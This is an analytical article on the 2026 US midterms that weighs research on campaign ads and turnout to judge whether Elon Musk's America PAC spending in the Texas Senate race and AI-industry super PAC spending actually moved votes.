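Radcliffe reported that night that Talarico had 60 percent of the vote. Counting was still under way, and Texas counties usually publish early votes first, so that share is not a reliable guide to the final margin. But the quick call suggests the race was not especially close, although August polls had shown only a narrow lead. Local television nevertheless treated the result as an upset. Ardary (2026) wrote in *What James Talarico’s political shockwave means for Texas* that it sent "shock waves" across the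 state and the country.

After the election, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about his spending on the midterms as a whole. Roughly half of the money he is known to have given went toward the Texas race, where Paxton lost. Musk also argued that things might have gone much worse without the money, but that argument is harder to apply to Texas than to the party's national results, because Republicans lost the Texas seat even if the money narrowed Paxton's defeat.

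## What research and the results say about the ads' effect

Ken Paxton lost the Texas Senate race by 55.1 percent to 43 percent (Radcliffe, 2026, *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*), a gap of about 1.2 million votes. Nobody knows how many votes he would have won without America PAC's ads, so the result doesn't prove that they failed. Political scientists have studied how ads affected the vote in other campaigns, and their findings allow a rough estimate for Texas. There is much less evidence on Build American AI's data center campaign.

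### Why a win or a loss proves little

Some groups spend on candidates who are almost certain to win, which raises their win rates whether or not their ads work. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Leading the Future also preferred safe seats, so a high win rate would be equally weak evidence that its ads worked.

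Other groups spend where their side is in trouble, which makes their spending look less effective. Musk put money into Texas after Republicans had begun to expect a "train wreck" there. Paxton lost badly despite heavy spending on his behalf, but he was already weak before most of the money arrived.

Ads from opposing sides can also cancel each other out. Mesa puts total ad spending in the Texas race above $500 million and says Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $16.5 million to help Talarico. If the ads for each candidate won the same number of votes, the result would be the same as if no ads had run, even though the ads worked.

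Sherrod Brown's last two Senate races in Ohio show how easily a sponsor can claim credit for a result. When Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake announced, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. Between the two races, the national mood turned against Republicans, which may explain the results better than the ads do.

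Allies of winning candidates make similar claims. The main super PAC behind Talarico credited an ad about immigration enforcement with helping him win his primary, then kept it on the air for 244 straight days, according to Political Wire's *Pro-Talarico PAC Pulls Back Curtain On Key Ad* (2026). The PAC relied on its own data, and a rise in support after an ad is weak evidence that the ad worked unless support rose less among similar people who did not see it.

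### Research on changing votes

In a field experiment, researchers pick voters at random to receive a campaign's message and later compare them with voters who weren't picked. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

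In rare cases, campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day could also change people's minds, but the effect faded. The nine new experiments tested personal contact, so they are less direct evidence about online ads.

The results for television ads are slightly different. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined races from 2000 to 2018 for six kinds of office, from president to state treasurer. The ads were not randomly assigned, so the study used two other methods to estimate their effect. It checked whether a county's vote shifted when the balance of advertising there changed between elections. As Newsday explains, it also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a media market boundary,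 which have similar voters but see different amounts of advertising.

Both methods showed that television ads win votes, and that their effects are much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters know less about a candidate for state treasurer, so they learn more from an ad. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly", though they can still matter in a close race.

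The two bodies of work can both be right, because an effect too small to show up in most experiments can still be visible across thousands of counties over many elections. Neither gives much reason to expect large shifts in Texas, where both Senate candidates were very well known by the fall.

Negative ads have no proven advantage. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner combined the results of 111 studies in a 2007 article, *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*. They found that people tend to remember attacks better, but found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes or keep people from voting. Attacks did slightly lower trust in government. The studies are older than most online political advertising, but they still count against the assumption that America PAC's ads worked because they were harsh enough to get attention.

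### Research on turnout

America PAC mostly wanted to get Republicans to vote, not to change minds. The television research is less encouraging for that goal, because Sides and his co-authors found that ads worked mainly by changing opinions of the candidates, and only a little by raising turnout.

The closest match to America PAC's online campaign is an experiment from the 2020 presidential election. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump by Acronym, a progressive group. The experiment covered 2 million voters in five battleground states who had moderate or low levels of political information and whom the campaign considered persuadable. The treatment group received ads for eight months, and the researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

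The ads did not change turnout overall. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The drop is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The records could not show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, a reanalysis by other researchers, gives a t-statistic of −2.09, against the usual cutoff of about ±1.96. The original team has since published five corrections in *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, and none of them changes a conclusion. According to the corrected text, the effects were much stronger on early voting than on election day voting.

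Mail can have a much larger effect, at least when it embarrasses people. Gerber, Green and Larimer tested this before Michigan's August 2006 primary by sending one of four letters to about 80,000 households and nothing to about 100,000 others. They published the results in 2008 as *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Reminder of civic duty | 31.5% |
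| Notice that researchers were studying who voted | 32.2% |
| The household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The household's and its neighbors' voting records | 37.8% |

The last letter, which also promised an updated list after the election, raised turnout by 8.1 points, about 20 times the effect of the 2020 online ads on Biden leaners.

America PAC used the same idea in the same state 20 years later, telling Michigan voters that "your neighbors will know" if they stayed home. But the 2006 letter printed real names and voting records, while a Facebook ad could only assert that such records existed. The experiment also took place in a quiet primary, whereas in a general election many of the people most open to a reminder already plan to vote.

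### How many votes $9.4 million could move in Texas

The low and high estimates below cover the $9.4 million that America PAC had spent against Talarico by about the start of October. They treat the money as spending on digital ads and mail.

Both cases assume that the ads changed nobody's choice of candidate, in line with Kalla and Broockman's average, and that everyone the ads reached leaned Republican. The second assumption is generous, since no campaign targets voters that accurately.

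In the low case, all the money goes to digital ads. Acronym's program cost about $4.45 per person in the 2020 experiment, so $9.4 million would cover 2.1 million people. Turnout in this case rises by 0.4 points, as it did among Biden leaners in the experiment.

In the high case, half the money goes to digital ads and half to mail. The digital effect doubles to 0.8 points, two standard errors above the 2020 estimate. Each piece of mail costs $1 and goes to a different voter, and turnout among those voters rises by 2 points. That increase is set at a quarter of the strongest Michigan letter's effect to allow for a busier election and for mail that may not have used social pressure at all.

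| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached by digital ads | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Gain in their turnout | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| People reached by mail | none | 4.7 million |
| Gain in their turnout | – | 2 points |
| Extra votes for Paxton | about 8,400 | about 102,000 |
| Share of Talarico's margin | 0.7% | 9% |
| Cost per extra vote | about $1,100 | about $90 |

The true number could be zero, because the 2020 ads did not raise turnout on average. Even if the mail had worked as well as the strongest Michigan letter, the total would be about 390,000 votes, a third of the margin.

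Each voter who switched would change the margin by two votes, since one candidate would lose a vote and the other would gain it. Even so, to win from the high case, Paxton would have needed almost 550,000 of Talarico's voters, or one in ten, to switch. That is a far larger effect than any in the research.

At the low-case rate, the roughly $61 million that America PAC had spent on the race by late October would have produced about 55,000 votes. The high-case rate cannot be applied to the full $61 million because that would require sending mail to 30 million different people, and Texas had 19.2 million registered voters.

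Mesa reports that Texas Republicans also depended on America PAC's field campaign to turn out their voters. Canvassing may have had a different return than the ads, so the estimate applies only to digital ads and mail.

### The data center campaign and public opinion

The effect to look for is a change in opinion about data centers, because Build American AI did not ask people to support a candidate. A good test would survey people in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin with the same questions before the campaign and again in late October, and compare places that received the ads with similar places that did not.

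None of the available polls isolates the campaign's effect. The Annenberg survey was national and ended six weeks before the campaign began. Ohio Northern University's survey measured opinion in one state at one time. Guardrails Action's poll included Ohio but not Kansas or Wisconsin, and its questions covered AI super PACs and companies, not Build American AI's ads.

The local votes can't show whether the ads changed any votes, because there was no earlier vote on the same questions to compare them with. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures nationwide, including all 21 in Ohio, where the group had spent at least $2.5 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The ads did not win majorities in those communities, but they may have narrowed some of the defeats.

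Research on candidate ads gives mixed guidance. Ads have more effect when people know little about the subject, so a resident who had never thought about data centers might have been open to an argument about jobs. But by September, many Ohio communities had been fighting over particular projects for months. Democrats also far outspent the group in Ohio.

If the effects of issue ads fade as quickly as those of candidate ads, the timing was poor too. The group wanted to influence state legislatures in 2027, and most people would have forgotten a September ad by then.

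Other advertisers, such as the Data Center Coalition in Ohio, make the campaign's effect even harder to isolate. White reported that in Kansas, the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". A Kansan who came to view AI more favorably in October could have seen either group's message.

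Stations' public files show where Build American AI bought television time, so researchers could still study the ads' effect by surveying people in neighboring counties that are in different media markets. Sides and his co-authors compared counties this way to study candidates' ads.

### Whether AI money hurt the candidates it backed

Critics of the AI industry argue that its support cost candidates votes as well as wasting money. In the Guardrails poll, three-quarters of voters said an AI super PAC's support would put them off a candidate. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data center construction, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). Charles Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, the group's affiliated PAC, said that AI super PACs were "more toxic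 with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group.

However, respondents learned something from the poll's questions that few voters would learn from the ads. People also tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote, and it would be extraordinary if one in four actually switched parties over AI.

In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of Make the Road Action argue that the backlash decided races. Their advocacy group canvassed in several contested areas. According to them, about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data analysis company, lost their seats, as did six of the eight who received the most from its executives. They also blame the defeats of two Pennsylvania Republicans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, partly on support for AI and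 data centers. America PAC had backed both men.

The Palantir figures would be more persuasive with a comparison to similar incumbents who took no such money, because Republicans in competitive seats were likely to lose in 2026 whoever funded them. The article has better evidence that data centers mattered to voters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 56 percent called them a key issue in their choice for Congress. But a candidate who loses votes for supporting data centers doesn't necessarily lose more because an AI super PAC bought ads.

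The critics' strongest example is South Carolina, where AI groups spent more than $4 million and Annie Andrews's attacks gave voters a chance to connect Darline Graham with the industry. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, where White counted only $171,000 and $81,000 in AI money, respectively.

Results on both sides of the AI debate also suggest that party mattered more. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by Public First, the network that favors regulation. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost in November.

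Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) made the more measured claim that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

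A network can gain influence even if it wins few votes, as long as lawmakers think it might spend against them. White argues that Fairshake had this influence in Congress and lost much of it when Brown won. Leading the Future had less of a reputation to lose. Its attack on Alex Bores was its main warning to other candidates, but the winner of that primary also campaigned on AI safety.

### Judgments of Musk's spending

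Two days after the election, the Associated Press wrote that Musk had come away with "the midterm's worst return on investment" (PBS News, *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms*, 2026). That is a fair description of what he paid and what his candidates won. Nobody has measured his return in the stricter sense, which is the number of votes or seats his money added.

The scale of the Republican defeat suggests causes much larger than any ad campaign. In Fortune's interview *A massive rebuke of the last two years of the Trump administration* (2026), Charlie Hunt, who studies elections at Boise State University, described a "big uniform shift toward the Democrats" in nearly every kind of place. He pointed to very high Democratic turnout and swings of 30 to 35 points among Hispanic voters in places such as Texas and Florida. Musk's ads cannot explain a shift that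 also happened where he did not advertise, and they were too small to stop it.

Texas allows a closer comparison, because Republicans lost other statewide races on the same ballot.

| Texas race | Republican | Votes | Lost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | Ken Paxton | 4.25 million | 12.1 points |
| Attorney general | Mayes Middleton | 4.50 million | 6.4 points |
| Lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick | 4.49 million | 6.1 points |

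Paxton received about 250,000 fewer votes than Middleton, his fellow Republican on the ticket, which suggests that the attacks on Talarico didn't change many minds in Paxton's favor. The attacks may have backfired, but Paxton's impeachment and Talarico's record fundraising are simpler explanations for the gap.

The comparison cannot show whether America PAC raised turnout. A Republican who voted because of its ads would probably have backed all three candidates, so the gain would not appear as a difference between them. Senator Ted Cruz's account suggests that any gain was too small. Among the groups his party had lost, he listed the kind of voters America PAC had set out to reach, "evangelical Christians who didn't show up with the same numbers and fervor" as before.

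Musk first joked about the result, writing on X, "guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time." He later argued that Republicans might have done much worse without him, which is possible but hard to test. A few thousand extra votes can decide a House seat, though they would not have changed the result in Texas. Evidence for his claim would have to include races that Republicans won by less than America PAC's likely effect, and the PAC's own voter lists would be the best place to start. If the PAC left a random group of its targeted voters out of the ads and mail, it could compare their turnout with that of the other targets.
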